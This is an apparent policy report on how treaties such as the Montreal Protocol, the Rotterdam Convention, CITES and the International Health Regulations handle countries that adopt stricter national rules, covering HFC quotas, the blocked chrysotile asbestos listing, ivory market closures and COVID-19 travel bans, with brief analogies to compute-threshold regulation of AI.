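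In November 2015 the parties finally agreed to negotiate an amendment, and they adopted it in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016) shows how far apart their proposals had been. The Protocol's technical panel had estimated the effect of each proposal in developing countries up to 2050. The North American proposal would have avoided about 76 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and cost the Protocol's aid fund between 3.4 and 5.3 billion dollars. India's would have avoided about a third as much, 26 billion tonnes, at more than twice the cost, between 9.3 and 14.2 billion dollars.

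Under the final deal, developed countries began their cuts in 2019. Most developing countries had to freeze consumption in 2024, while India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states have until 2028. Countries with very hot climates received an exemption, and Russia, Belarus and three Central Asian states got easier early cuts. The amendment entered into force at the start of 2019, nearly ten years after the process began.

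### What the EU's quota cost

Prices for the HFCs with the strongest warming effect rose from mid-2017, as traders prepared for the large cut in January 2018. Prices peaked at 6 to 13 times their 2015 level, according to *Support contract for an Evaluation and Impact assessment* (Birchby, Dubey and colleagues, 2022), a study for the European Commission. At the end of 2020, European gas distributors were still paying 50 to 400 per cent more than the world price.

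These increases cost users of the gases, such as supermarkets and car owners, an average of 1.71 billion euros a year between 2015 and 2019. Birchby and colleagues do not count this as a net cost to the economy, because the EU gave the quotas away and the companies that held them gained as much as their customers lost. Switching to other technology cost a further 0.46 billion euros a year, or about 6 euros per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent avoided, well below the 16 euros the Commission had earlier forecast for 2030. Altogether, compliance added about 1 per cent to what users spent on buying and running refrigeration and air conditioning. In return, HFC supply, measured by its warming effect, fell by 47 per cent between 2015 and 2019.

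The gap between European and world prices also made smuggling profitable. Birchby and colleagues found evidence of imports outside the quota system, but concluded that they could not estimate the amount accurately. Their figures for emissions avoided are therefore probably too high if they are based on reported sales.

The quota rules made enforcement harder. The law reserves part of the quota for new companies, and some owners registered several firms to claim several shares. The number of bulk importers grew more than twentyfold between 2012 and 2019. The law required an independent audit only above 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and as more firms divided the reserve, their individual shares fell below that limit. By 2019, 8 per cent of the reported quantity was exempt from mandatory checks. Penalties also varied between member states, and some were low compared with what a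 smuggler could earn. If a country sets a strict compute threshold, developers might similarly split projects between subsidiaries to keep each below the limit.

The EU has nevertheless gone further. A regulation adopted in February 2024 cuts the quota from about 43 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025 to 22 million in 2027 and 9 million in 2030, and ends HFC sales in 2050. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2024) calls this the world's first total HFC phase-out. The regulation also bans the gases in particular products, including small split air conditioners from 2035. Schnatz (2026) told an industry conference that these rules apply to every manufacturer and importer selling in the EU, and that companies were redesigning products around propane, which the quota does not restrict.

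### Whether the early movers brought the treaty along

Early movers have claimed credit for both treaty changes. Baumann, Elsner and colleagues (2017), in *1987–2017*, a history by the German Environment Agency, credit Germany's 1991 law with clearing the way for stricter rules in Europe and worldwide. Birchby and colleagues conclude that the EU's regulation gave "crucial impetus" to the Kigali negotiations because it provided member states with a joint position and showed other countries that ambitious cuts were possible. Both judgements come from bodies with an interest in the answer, and neither study tests what would have happened without the early rules.

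The German claim is more convincing for Europe than for the rest of the world. The EC adopted Germany's end date about a year after Germany did. But the United States had done the most to prevent a 1997 deadline, and it changed its position as evidence of ozone loss accumulated. In February 1992 President George H. W. Bush announced that American production would stop by the end of 1995, and the treaty adopted the same date nine months later. The same evidence was pushing the early movers to act, so the treaty might have followed a similar course without them.

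Companies' interests had changed as well. A few large chemical firms, including DuPont and Allied Signal, were developing the substitutes, and a worldwide ban would create a market for them. Without a ban, buyers had little reason to switch, since a common CFC refrigerant cost 50 cents a pound in 1987 and its HFC replacement was projected to cost 3 dollars in 1994. Talbot suggests that the 1990 agreement may have succeeded because governments expected feasible substitutes soon. But the industry did not want the ban to come too early, because some of the substitutes were weaker ozone-depleting chemicals that a faster phase-out might make unprofitable.

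Developing countries joined for other reasons. China and India had made clear that they would not join without money and access to technology. In 1990 the parties set up a fund with 160 million dollars for its first three years, and promised 80 million more if both countries joined. China joined in June 1991. The Protocol also restricts trade in the controlled chemicals between parties and non-parties, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers. The fund and the trade restrictions did more to prevent leakage than any early phase-out could. Talbot cites an estimate that global CFC use would triple if the developing countries outside the treaty came to consume as much as developed ones.

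For HFCs, the order of events counts against the EU's claim. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed the amendment five years before the EU's law, and the United States proposed one almost six years before its own domestic rule. The governments most active in the negotiations were not always the first to restrict the gases at home. The last opponents also received concessions on the issues they had been arguing about, namely later deadlines and an exemption for hot climates. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of the final week credits private meetings, a willingness to compromise and pressure from more than 40 ministers.

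The EU also had not yet shown that deep cuts were affordable when delegates met in Kigali. Its quota had fallen by only 7 per cent, and the price rises came the following year. But a large market had committed itself by law, and companies were responding. The number of European firms working with natural refrigerants such as propane and carbon dioxide rose from 400 to 650 between 2013 and 2016. This probably made it harder to argue that there were no alternatives, even if it did not settle who should pay for them.

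The EU's own law also did not cover the Kigali Amendment's last step. The treaty requires developed countries to reach 15 per cent of their baseline in 2036, while the EU's 2014 schedule stopped at 21 per cent in 2030. The baselines differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but *Strengthening the F-Gas Regulation to Address Hydrofluorocarbons and Sulphur Hexafluoride* (2020), a paper by the environmental group ECOS, confirms that the EU had to adjust its schedule to comply.

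## Asbestos: the Rotterdam Convention and a listing blocked since 2006

Asbestos is the commercial name for six fibrous minerals that resist heat and strengthen cement. People who inhale the fibres can develop lung cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, often decades later. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is the only type with significant commercial use this century. In 2006 the parties to the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, considered their expert committee's recommendation to add chrysotile to the treaty's list. A few governments objected, and at least one has objected at every regular conference since, ten conferences in all. Listing requires consensus, so these objections blocked it, whereas the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure would have let the majority outvote them. Countries that wanted tighter control of asbestos therefore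 had to act alone.

### What a listing does and why one party can stop it

The Convention has been in force since 2004 and has 167 parties. Its list, Annex III, contains 56 chemicals, mostly pesticides. A listing starts with national law. The treaty text, reproduced in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Rotterdam Convention* (2004), requires a party that bans or severely restricts a chemical to notify the secretariat within 90 days. Once the secretariat has valid notifications from two regions of the world, the Chemical Review Committee, a group of experts designated by governments, checks them against the treaty's criteria. The committee may then recommend the chemical to the conference of the parties, which decides whether to list it.

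After a chemical is listed, each party has nine months to state whether it will accept imports of it, refuse them or accept them on conditions. Exporting parties must make their companies comply with that decision. Under this prior informed consent procedure, a country that wants the chemical can keep buying it, so a listing is not a ban. A party that refuses imports must refuse them from every country and stop producing the chemical for its own market, so it cannot use the procedure to protect domestic producers.

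The list in Annex III is the part of the treaty that most needs regular updating, but it is also the hardest to change. The parties can amend the main text or add a new annex by a three-quarters vote if they have exhausted all efforts at consensus. Only changes to Annex III always need consensus. These changes also bind every party without ratification or a right to opt out, which probably explains why governments wanted a veto over them.

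The stricter-measures clause, Article 15(4), preserves the right of parties to "take action that is more stringently protective of human health and the environment" than the Convention requires. The action must be consistent with the Convention and in accordance with international law, the same two conditions as in the Basel Convention. The first condition hardly matters for chrysotile, because the Convention gives nobody a right to sell asbestos and its rule about treating all sources alike applies only to listed chemicals.

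A country can ban chrysotile with or without a listing, but the Rotterdam Convention obliges exporting countries to help enforce the ban only if the chemical is listed, and any one party can block a listing. The Basel Convention, by contrast, obliges exporting countries to respect any ban on waste imports that a party has notified. Poor countries with weak customs controls lose the most under Rotterdam's rule. If a compute treaty also made other countries' help depend on a threshold that only consensus could change, a deadlock would leave a country with a stricter limit to enforce it alone.

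Some exporting countries voluntarily apply a consent rule to chemicals the convention has not listed. According to the draft report of the Rotterdam Convention (2025), one delegate told the conference that his group of countries already requires importers' explicit consent before exporting two of the unlisted pesticides, and that the system works well. For chrysotile, the main exporters would have to do the same, but two of them, Russia and Kazakhstan, oppose even listing it.

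### Who objected, and on what grounds

The conference agreed in 2006 that chrysotile met the criteria for listing, so in principle only the decision to list it remained. The Convention already lists the other five types of asbestos, which have almost no commercial use. Canada, then a large exporter, was among the countries opposed to adding chrysotile. In June 2011 a UN spokesman again named Canada as an opponent, along with four other countries, Insurance Journal (2011) reported. The parties added three pesticides to the list at their meeting that month, so the procedure still worked when nobody had much to lose from a listing.

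The table shows the countries named as opponents at five of the ten conferences. The 2013 names come from *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos* in The Irish Times, and the 2017 names come from *Asbestos blocked for 6th time from hazardous substances list*, a trade union report by NTUC Phl. The 2023 names come from *UN Convention Defiled* by Kazan-Allen, who campaigns for a worldwide ban. The 2025 names come from *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025), a daily record of the negotiations.

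| Conference | Countries named as opposing the listing |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Vietnam |
| 2013 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Ukraine, Vietnam, Zimbabwe |
| 2017 | Belarus, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Syria, Zimbabwe |
| 2023 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Zimbabwe |
| 2025 | Belarus, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Russia, Zimbabwe |

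Canada and Ukraine changed sides and spoke for the listing in 2023, but other countries still objected, so it remained blocked. New members can also bring new vetoes. Belarus could only speak as an observer in 2017, but by 2025 it had joined the Convention and could block the listing itself.

In 2025, more than thirty delegations, including the EU's, spoke in favour of listing chrysotile. Russia and Kyrgyzstan said there was no evidence that it is harmful, and Kazakhstan considered the evidence insufficient. Zimbabwe wanted to wait for new evidence. India, Belarus, Laos and Kyrgyzstan cited chrysotile's importance to their economies. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the Triple Conference of the Parties* (2025) says these arguments fall outside the Convention's criteria. The science is not seriously in doubt. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classifies all forms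 of asbestos, including chrysotile, as causing cancer in humans.

A listing bans nothing, but governments fight it hard because they expect it to affect buyers. Brazil complained at the 2025 conference that private certification schemes for farm products use Annex III to decide which pesticides to prohibit. Other delegates doubted that the effect was large, and one cited a study that found no conclusive evidence that listing changed the price of certain pesticides or the trade in them. The asbestos industry may benefit commercially from the lack of a listing. Solidar Suisse, a Swiss aid organisation, and several unions suggested that the industry cites this lack as a sign that chrysotile is safe and uses it to avoid health labels.

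The same rule holds up other chemicals. In 2025 the conference listed two pesticides, carbosulfan and fenthion, and failed to agree on eight substances:

- the pesticides acetochlor, chlorpyrifos, iprodione, methyl bromide and paraquat
- certain concentrated liquid products containing paraquat, which the conference had first considered in 2013
- mercury
- chrysotile

Several Latin American countries opposed the paraquat listings because their farmers rely on the chemical to control weeds. On 4 May, the parties to the Stockholm Convention, a related treaty on long-lasting pollutants, agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos worldwide, with exemptions for some uses. Four days later, Russia blocked the much milder Rotterdam listing of chlorpyrifos, as Allan and colleagues recorded.

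A blocked listing can eventually succeed, as fenthion's did. The conference agreed in 2015 that fenthion met the criteria for listing, but a few countries blocked it, saying they had no other way to control quelea, birds that eat grain crops in Africa. Nobody at the conference seemed sure why the opposition ended, though one observer suggested that the secretariat's advice on other ways to control the birds had helped. Asbestos is different because a substitute made elsewhere would not help the industry that mines it.

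Opponents of listing chrysotile have also tried to end the discussion. In 2025, Kazakhstan proposed that the conference drop any item it had not settled after three regular meetings, which would have removed chrysotile from the agenda. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal after a debate. The parties will consider chrysotile again at their next conference, planned for Panama in April 2027.

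### The attempt to vote around the veto

In 2022 Switzerland, Australia and Mali proposed a way around the consensus rule. They wanted a second list, Annex VIII, for chemicals that the expert committee had recommended but the conference could not agree to put on Annex III. Parties could add a chemical to it by a three-quarters vote. The proposal did not change the consensus rule for Annex III, and its supporters argued that the parties could adopt it by a three-quarters vote, like any other amendment. They had a precedent in the annex on compliance, which the parties had voted to add in 2019 after fifteen years of talks, according to *The Chemicals Treaties (BRS Treaties)*, a factsheet from the Pacific environmental organisation SPREP.

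The proposal came to a vote on 12 May 2023, the last day of that year's conference. China argued that it amounted to a change to Annex III and therefore needed consensus. Russia and Saudi Arabia said the sponsors had revised it too late. When Nigeria called for a vote, Russia twice appealed against the president's decision to hold one, and each appeal required a secret ballot. The president won both, by 90 and 95 votes out of 141.

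In the final ballot, 92 of the 132 parties voting (just under 70 per cent) supported the amendment, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023). This was seven votes short of the 99 needed. The Convention does not count abstentions, so the other 40 parties voted against, which matches the number India gave afterwards. India added that these countries represented more than half of the world's population.

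Kazan-Allen notes that many delegates had left by the time of the vote, but their absence probably did not decide it. Nine fewer parties voted in the final ballot than in the two appeals. If all nine had voted yes, the amendment would have had 101 votes out of 141, still short of the 106 it needed. Only six countries had spoken against listing chrysotile three days earlier, but at least 34 others voted to keep the consensus rule, so many governments that had not opposed the listing wanted to keep their own veto for other chemicals. The United States, which has not joined the Convention and has no vote, also urged the parties to preserve consensus.

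Even a successful vote would have had limited effect on the asbestos trade. According to a Rotterdam Convention leaflet on the proposal (2023), the amendment would have taken effect only after three quarters of the parties ratified it, and would have bound only those that did. With the present membership, that means 126 ratifications. Russia and Kazakhstan could have stayed out and kept exporting chrysotile. The new annex would mainly have given the countries that joined it a shared list and better information about the chemicals they import.

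### National bans and the countries that changed sides

About 70 countries have banned asbestos, though counts differ because many laws contain exemptions. The deadlock therefore did not prevent national bans. Article 15(4) is also hard to credit with them, since several European countries banned asbestos before the Rotterdam Convention existed, and the EU required all its members to have a ban by 2005.

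Canada stopped opposing the Rotterdam listing only after its asbestos industry had almost disappeared. It already used little asbestos at home and exported nearly all it mined, and its last two mines stopped production in 2011. In September 2012 a new government in Quebec, the province where the mines were, promised to cancel a loan meant to reopen one of them. The federal government then announced that it would no longer oppose the listing. By then Russia, the world's largest producer, had joined the Convention and could block the listing instead. Canada's own ban took effect at the end of 2018, with a few exemptions.

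The United States cut its use of asbestos almost to nothing before it had a working ban. A court struck down most of the EPA's 1989 ban, but consumption still fell. Flanagan (2026) reports in *Asbestos*, the US Geological Survey's annual summary, that the country consumed 803,000 tonnes of raw asbestos in 1973 and 500 tonnes or less in every year since 2018. He attributes the fall to health concerns, companies' legal liability and better substitutes. The EPA adopted a new ban on chrysotile in March 2024, and imports of raw fibre ended that May. Chlorine manufacturers were still using about 50 tonnes a year from old stocks in 2025. Most of the remaining plants that use asbestos must switch to other materials by 2029 and the rest by 2036, though asbestos gaskets may be used to handle nuclear waste until the end of 2037. Legal proceedings could still change these dates.

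A national ban does not always end production for export. Brazil's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that mining, selling and using asbestos were unconstitutional, and upheld the ruling in 2023. The country's only remaining producer still exported about 167,000 tonnes in 2024. The state of Goiás, where it operates, has given it five years to stop, but the period begins only when the company and the state agree on a plan for closing the mine, which they had not done by September 2025. Brazil nevertheless spoke in favour of the Rotterdam listing in 2025, so a country can export asbestos and still accept that buyers should give informed consent.

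### What happened to world consumption

Flanagan estimates that the world used 930,000 tonnes of asbestos in 2025, almost 55 per cent less than the roughly 2 million tonnes it used in 2000. He estimates that mines produced 310,000 tonnes in Russia that year, 250,000 each in China and Kazakhstan, and 150,000 in Brazil. Most of the asbestos goes into cement pipes, roofing sheets and other building materials in Asia.

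The recent part of this decline is probably a data error. The Russian figure is less than half the country's earlier average of about 715,000 tonnes a year. An unnamed source quoted in *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain* (Kazan-Allen, 2026) calls the low world totals "a bit of a mirage" and says that, according to newer data, Russia is producing at its usual rate. The US Geological Survey had not corrected its asbestos figures by late May 2026, but the source's account fits the previous edition of those figures (USGS, 2025), which put world consumption at 1.1 to 1.4 million tonnes in every year from 2015 to 2024. If consumption is still in that range, it has fallen by 30 to 45 per cent since 2000, and most or all of that fall came before 2015.

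Demand was also falling in countries without bans, as the American figures show, so the bans cannot explain the whole decline. But bans can keep asbestos from returning to a market, and they protect people there from new exposure. They have not removed the demand for cheap building materials in countries that still allow asbestos, and world use has been roughly level for a decade even though Canada and others adopted bans in that time. Without a listing, exporters can keep supplying those countries outside the consent procedure, unless the importing government has its own controls.

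### Why France's ban survived a trade challenge

Canada also fought national bans through trade law. France banned the production, import and sale of asbestos from the start of 1997, with narrow, temporary exceptions where no safer substitute would work. Canada challenged the ban at the WTO in 1998, in *EC – Asbestos*. It argued that a total ban went too far because workers could handle modern chrysotile products safely under strict rules, an approach called controlled use.

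A WTO panel ruled for France in 2000, and the Appellate Body confirmed the result in March 2001, though for partly different reasons. The panel found that France had discriminated by treating foreign chrysotile asbestos worse than domestic substitutes, such as cellulose and glass fibres. It considered these "like" products because they serve the same purposes. The panel then excused the ban under the GATT's health exception.

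The Appellate Body rejected the first step. It held that the panel should have counted the cancer risk when it compared the products, since toxicity is a physical property and affects what buyers want. Canada had not shown that a carcinogenic fibre was like a much safer one, so it had not proved discrimination. The Appellate Body also upheld the panel's findings on the health exception, so France would have had a defence even if Canada had proved discrimination.

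The evidence of harm was strong. International bodies had recognised chrysotile as a cause of cancer since 1977, and a French medical research institute had reviewed the evidence in 1996, shortly before the government announced the ban. All four scientists the panel consulted agreed that chrysotile fibres and chrysotile cement endanger health. Canada complained that nobody had put a number on the risk from the cement products, but the Appellate Body ruled that a government may assess a risk qualitatively. It added that a government may rely in good faith on a qualified and respected minority view instead of the majority scientific opinion.

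The judges also accepted that France could choose to stop the spread of asbestos-related disease. They found that controlled use was not a real alternative because it would have left some of the risk in place. It might work in a factory, but it was much less reliable for builders and for people who cut into old walls at home. At the 2025 Rotterdam conference, an international alliance of unions in the chrysotile industry was still arguing that workers know how to use chrysotile safely.

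France banned domestic products as well as imports and made no exception for favoured trading partners, so it avoided the mistake that later lost Brazil its case on retreaded tyres. France also won without an international listing to support it, because the Rotterdam Convention had not yet entered into force. Chrysotile is still not on Annex III, so a country can defend a strict health rule at the WTO while the relevant treaty is deadlocked.

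A government that barred AI models trained above a national compute limit from its market could rely on the ruling only if it showed a comparable danger. It would not need a precise estimate of that danger or a scientific consensus. But France could cite decades of research on people who had inhaled asbestos fibres, while a government with a limit of 10²³ FLOP would have to explain why a model just above the limit is more dangerous than one just below it.

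## Wildlife trade and epidemics: clauses that ask a country to consult or to justify itself

A party to the Montreal Protocol that adopts stricter limits than the protocol requires doesn't have to tell the others or give reasons. But since 1987, the parties to the main treaty on wildlife trade have asked importing countries to consult the countries where a species lives before restricting trade in it. Under the World Health Organization's rules on epidemics, a government that closes its border against the organisation's advice is legally required to explain why.

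### The right to be stricter under CITES

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora (CITES) has been in force since 1975 and has 185 parties. It regulates trade in species listed in its appendices. Appendix I covers species that trade has endangered, and parties may allow trade in them only in exceptional circumstances. Trade in Appendix II species requires a permit, which the exporting country may issue only after finding that the trade will not threaten the species' survival. Moving a species between lists requires a two-thirds majority of the parties voting.

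The stricter-measures clause in CITES (1973), Article XIV(1), lets each party set tougher national rules on trading, taking, possessing or transporting listed species, or ban these activities completely. It also lets parties restrict trade in unlisted species. The clause does not require them to notify anyone, give scientific grounds or respect other international law, although WTO members remain bound by WTO rules.

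Governments often use this right. In *Cooperation between Parties and promotion of multilateral measures* (2007), the CITES secretariat found that 75 per cent of the parties that reported for 2003–2004 had stricter rules on trade. Some governments wanted to protect a native species or close a loophole that smugglers used. Others wanted to protect local producers from competition or avoid criticism from campaigners. An earlier secretariat paper, *Stricter domestic measures (Decision 10.13)* (1999), gives examples. The EU, Japan, Namibia and the United States required import permits, which the treaty does not require, for some or all Appendix II species. Australia wanted a management plan from the exporting country and had refused caviar imports as a result.

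An importing country's stricter rule affects people in the range states, the countries where the species lives. In 1987 the parties therefore adopted a resolution, *Interpretation of Article XIV, paragraph 1, of the Convention*. It recommends that a party planning stricter rules on a foreign species make every reasonable effort to notify the range states as early as possible, and consult those that want to discuss the rules. The resolution is not binding and sets no deadline.

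Five years later Botswana, Malawi, Namibia and Zimbabwe complained in *Stricter domestic measures* (1992) that importers often ignored this resolution, which they called "perhaps, too polite". They objected to import rules based on the view that CITES was too lenient, but not to rules that helped range states enforce their own laws. They proposed that importing countries adopt only stricter measures that producing countries believed would help conservation. The secretariat agreed that parties often ignored the resolution, but advised against the proposal because it would restrict a right that the treaty guarantees.

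In 1997, France proposed a milder draft, *Interpretation of Article XIV, paragraph 1*, which would have asked parties to limit stricter measures to species found on their own territory, except in special circumstances such as confirmed fraud. Neither proposal changed the 1987 resolution. InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental treaties, still listed it as active in 2023.

The parties have since also asked each other to review, "as and when appropriate", whether their stricter measures are effective and necessary. This request is in a decision with the same title as the 2007 paper, *Cooperation between Parties and promotion of multilateral measures*. The parties also planned to have a consultant ask governments for their reasons, but in 2013 they repealed the decision ordering that study. In 2016 the conference repeated the call for early notice specifically for hunting trophies,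 according to Conservation Frontlines' *CITES COP 17 And Africa* (2018).

At the 2025 conference in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, exporting countries raised a more practical complaint about delays in the permit system. Cameroon, supported by Gabon, asked for clear and predictable deadlines, which the United States and the EU opposed. The conference instead voted 71 to 17, with 13 abstentions, to recommend that countries with stricter measures handle the paperwork "in a timely and efficient manner" (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *20th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties (CITES CoP20)*, 2025).

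The parties also revised a resolution, *Permits and certificates*, to ask countries with stricter rules to tell the others, as far as possible, how those rules operate in practice. Once informed, exporting countries should not issue permits that conflict with those rules. This arrangement resembles the Basel Convention's register of import bans, except that Basel obliges exporting countries to cooperate and CITES only recommends it.

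### Ivory and a rule that neither side can change

In 1989 the parties put all African elephants on Appendix I, which ended legal international trade in new ivory. They later moved the elephants of Botswana, Namibia, Zimbabwe and South Africa to Appendix II, on conditions that still rule out ordinary ivory exports. With special permission, some of these countries sold about 50 tonnes of government-owned ivory to Japan in 1999, and all four sold about 100 tonnes to China and Japan in 2008.

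The parties have not agreed on a change in either direction since then. Proposals to reopen sales failed in 2016, 2019 and 2022, and so did proposals to return all African elephants to Appendix I. In Samarkand, Namibia asked for permission to sell its registered stocks of raw ivory. Botswana, Japan and China supported the proposal, but it received 22 of the 69 votes it needed, with 81 against and 14 abstentions.

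Supporters of tighter rules turned to domestic ivory markets. CITES defines trade as movement across borders, so it does not regulate a Beijing shop selling ivory to a local customer. But a legal shop gives smugglers a place to sell new ivory as old stock. In 2016 the conference recommended that countries close any domestic market that contributes to poaching or illegal trade. Several large markets closed around then or in the following years.

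| Market | Start of near-total ban | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | July 2016 | Antiques at least 100 years old; some objects containing little ivory |
| Mainland China | End of 2017 | Certified antiques sold at auction |
| EU | Early 2022 | Certified antiques from before 1947; musical instruments from before 1975 |
| United Kingdom | June 2022 | Narrow categories of old or artistically important items |

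The American and Chinese presidents had promised in 2015 to end their countries' domestic trade, so the two most important governments had already decided before the conference made its recommendation. The recommendation probably made the later closures easier to defend. It has not persuaded Japan, which still has a legal market and maintains that the market does not contribute to poaching.

At the Samarkand conference, Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Niger and Senegal proposed putting more pressure on countries with open ivory markets. Japan, New Zealand, Namibia and others replied that CITES has no mandate over domestic markets, and the conference did not adopt the proposal. It did ask parties that have not closed their markets to report what they are doing to close them. The conference had also wanted an analysis of how ivory seizures relate to domestic markets, but its technical advisers concluded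 that it was not feasible.

### What happened to prices and poaching

Lucy Vigne and Esmond Martin surveyed Chinese ivory markets for Save the Elephants and found that the wholesale price of raw ivory fell from 2,100 dollars a kilogram in early 2014 to 730 dollars in early 2017. Most of this fall came before China announced the date of its ban, and all of it came before the last licensed shops closed. Traders may have anticipated the ban after China promised it in 2015, but the Chinese economy was also slowing, and a campaign against corruption had made expensive gifts risky.

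Poaching had started to decline even earlier. Severin Hauenstein and colleagues estimated in 2019 that poachers killed more than 10 per cent of Africa's elephants in 2011 and less than 4 per cent in 2017. Changes in poaching over time followed ivory prices in China, while differences between sites were related to local poverty and national corruption. The study supports the idea that weaker Chinese demand saves elephants, but it can't show how much the closures contributed because its data end in the year China's ban took effect.

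The most direct evidence of the ban's effect comes from surveys of Chinese consumers for the conservation groups WWF and TRAFFIC. In 2017, 31 per cent of respondents said they had bought ivory in the previous year. In 2018, after the ban, 14 per cent did. Some people may have been less willing to admit buying ivory once it was illegal, so the true fall was probably smaller.

China's ban reduced ivory sales in a very large market, but part of the trade moved to neighbouring countries, as happened when China refused plastic waste. Vigne and Martin reported in 2017 that the ivory market in Laos was the fastest growing in the world and that most of its buyers were Chinese. Ivory was cheaper there, and the government did little to stop its sale. The growth began before China's ban, so the ban did not cause all of it.

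### The objection from southern Africa

Southern African governments argue that import bans and market closures take money from the people who have to live with elephants. In their 1992 paper, Botswana, Malawi, Namibia and Zimbabwe argued that this could also harm wildlife, because landowners set aside more land for wild animals when the animals are profitable. If importing countries refuse the products, that land goes back to cattle or crops, and the animals lose their habitat. The argument also applies to hunting trophies. In 2024 Botswana's president, Mokgweetsi Masisi, threatened to send 20,000 elephants to Germany because its environment ministry wanted tighter limits on trophy imports.

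In Samarkand, Namibia again argued that the trade would fund conservation. It promised to spend the proceeds from its ivory and rhino horn on this work, for which existing funds were shrinking. Some delegates thought the treaty put countries at a disadvantage for conserving their wildlife successfully. The conference had just let Kazakhstan resume trade in the horns of the saiga, an antelope whose numbers there had risen from 21,000 in 2003 to nearly 4 million. Namibia's elephants and rhinos had also recovered, though less sharply.

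Kenya, Benin, Niger and other range states replied that legal sales from one country would raise demand everywhere and endanger weaker herds in other countries. They pointed to the surge in poaching after the 2008 sale. The economists Solomon Hsiang and Nitin Sekar estimated in 2016 that announcing that sale increased illegal ivory production by about two thirds. Statisticians familiar with the poaching data disputed their method, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The sale clearly did not reduce poaching, although some of its supporters had hoped it would.

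The 2008 sale also earned less than one might expect from the argument about income. The four governments received about 15 million dollars for roughly 100 tonnes, or 150 dollars a kilogram. A few years later, Chinese wholesalers were paying many times that. The case for trophy hunting is stronger, because hunters pay every year and some of the money goes directly to local communities. In Samarkand the conference agreed to hold a workshop on other ways to finance elephant conservation, which at least addresses the complaint.

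National market closures have made the vote at CITES less decisive. The campaign group IFAW pointed out before the conference that Namibia had no obvious buyer, since China had closed its market and Japan had shown no interest in buying more. Even if two thirds of the parties agreed to reopen the trade, it would not restart until a large importing country changed its own law. Range states can't outvote a national ban, so consultation is one of the few ways they can influence it.

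### Article 43 of the International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations bind almost every country. The members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the current version in 2005, after the SARS epidemic. Countries agree to report dangerous outbreaks quickly, and in return other countries agree to avoid unnecessary restrictions on their travel and trade. In an emergency, the WHO issues temporary recommendations, which are not binding.

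Article 43 permits "additional health measures" that give the same protection as the WHO's recommendations or more. It attaches these conditions:

1. The government must base its decision on scientific principles, the available evidence of a risk to health and any specific advice from the WHO. If the evidence is insufficient, it may rely on whatever information is available.
2. The measure may not restrict international traffic more, or intrude on people more, than reasonably available alternatives that would give the appropriate level of protection.
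3. If the measure significantly interferes with traffic, the government must report it to the WHO within 48 hours of introducing it and give the health reasons. Refusing entry to travellers or goods, or delaying them by more than 24 hours, generally counts as significant interference.
4. The WHO passes this information to other countries and may ask the government to reconsider. The government does not have to comply.
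5. The government must review the measure within three months. A country that the measure affects may also ask for consultations, in order to clarify the reasons and look for a solution acceptable to both sides.

The test in the second condition resembles the WTO's necessity test, under which France successfully defended its asbestos ban. But a WTO member can bring a complaint before a panel without the other side's consent, whereas a dispute under the Health Regulations goes to arbitration only if both countries accept it.

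### COVID-19 and the missing reasons

The WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020 and advised against restrictions on travel and trade. By 7 February it knew of 72 countries that had restricted travel anyway. Only 23 of them had officially reported their measures to the WHO. By late April, all 217 destinations that the UN's tourism agency was tracking had some kind of restriction, and 72 per cent had closed completely to international tourists.

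Governments had gone beyond WHO advice before, though never on this scale. Wendy Rhymer and Rick Speare found that 58 countries exceeded its travel recommendations during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016. The duty to give reasons was the same then, so it cannot explain why more countries did so during COVID-19. COVID-19 spread more easily, reached far more countries and frightened governments more.

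Going beyond the WHO's advice does not in itself break the Regulations. In February 2020, sixteen specialists in global health law argued in *The Lancet* that many of the restrictions on travel from China did, because the restrictions lacked scientific support and less restrictive alternatives were available. The evidence soon became more mixed. Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that China's own closure of Wuhan to travel reduced cases reaching other countries by almost 80 per cent until mid-February. They also calculated that even a 90 per cent cut in travel to and from mainland China would have only a modest effect on the epidemic unless transmission within communities fell as well. A government could therefore argue that closing its border early would gain some time, but not that it would be enough. Failing to report the reasons to the WHO is harder to excuse, because doing so would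 not have delayed the closure.

The restrictions that followed the discovery of the Omicron variant had a much weaker justification. South Africa reported the variant to the WHO on 24 November 2021. The United Kingdom announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries the next day, and the EU and the United States followed within two days. By 28 November, 56 countries had introduced travel measures because of Omicron. Dutch scientists later found the variant in samples that had been taken in the Netherlands before South Africa's report. The United States barred most travellers from eight southern African countries but not from European countries with confirmed cases, a distinction that is difficult to justify on health grounds.

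South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for detecting the variant quickly. The WHO warned that blanket bans would not stop the spread and could discourage countries from reporting outbreaks. The United Kingdom lifted its restrictions on 15 December and the United States on 31 December, by which time Omicron was spreading fast in both countries. Both acted before the three-month deadline for reviewing the measures.

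### What the 2024 amendments changed

WHO members amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries in September 2025. The United States rejected them. The amendments create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and require WHO, when it issues recommendations, to consider the need to keep health workers and essential supplies moving. They also set up a committee of all the parties that may only advise and assist with implementation, and the text describes it as non-punitive.

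The main requirements of Article 43 have not changed. A government has 48 hours to send its reasons, and the WHO can only ask it to reconsider. During the negotiations, some countries proposed giving the WHO's view more legal force. Governments that had closed their borders in 2020 had reason to resist that.

### Whether the duties changed what governments did

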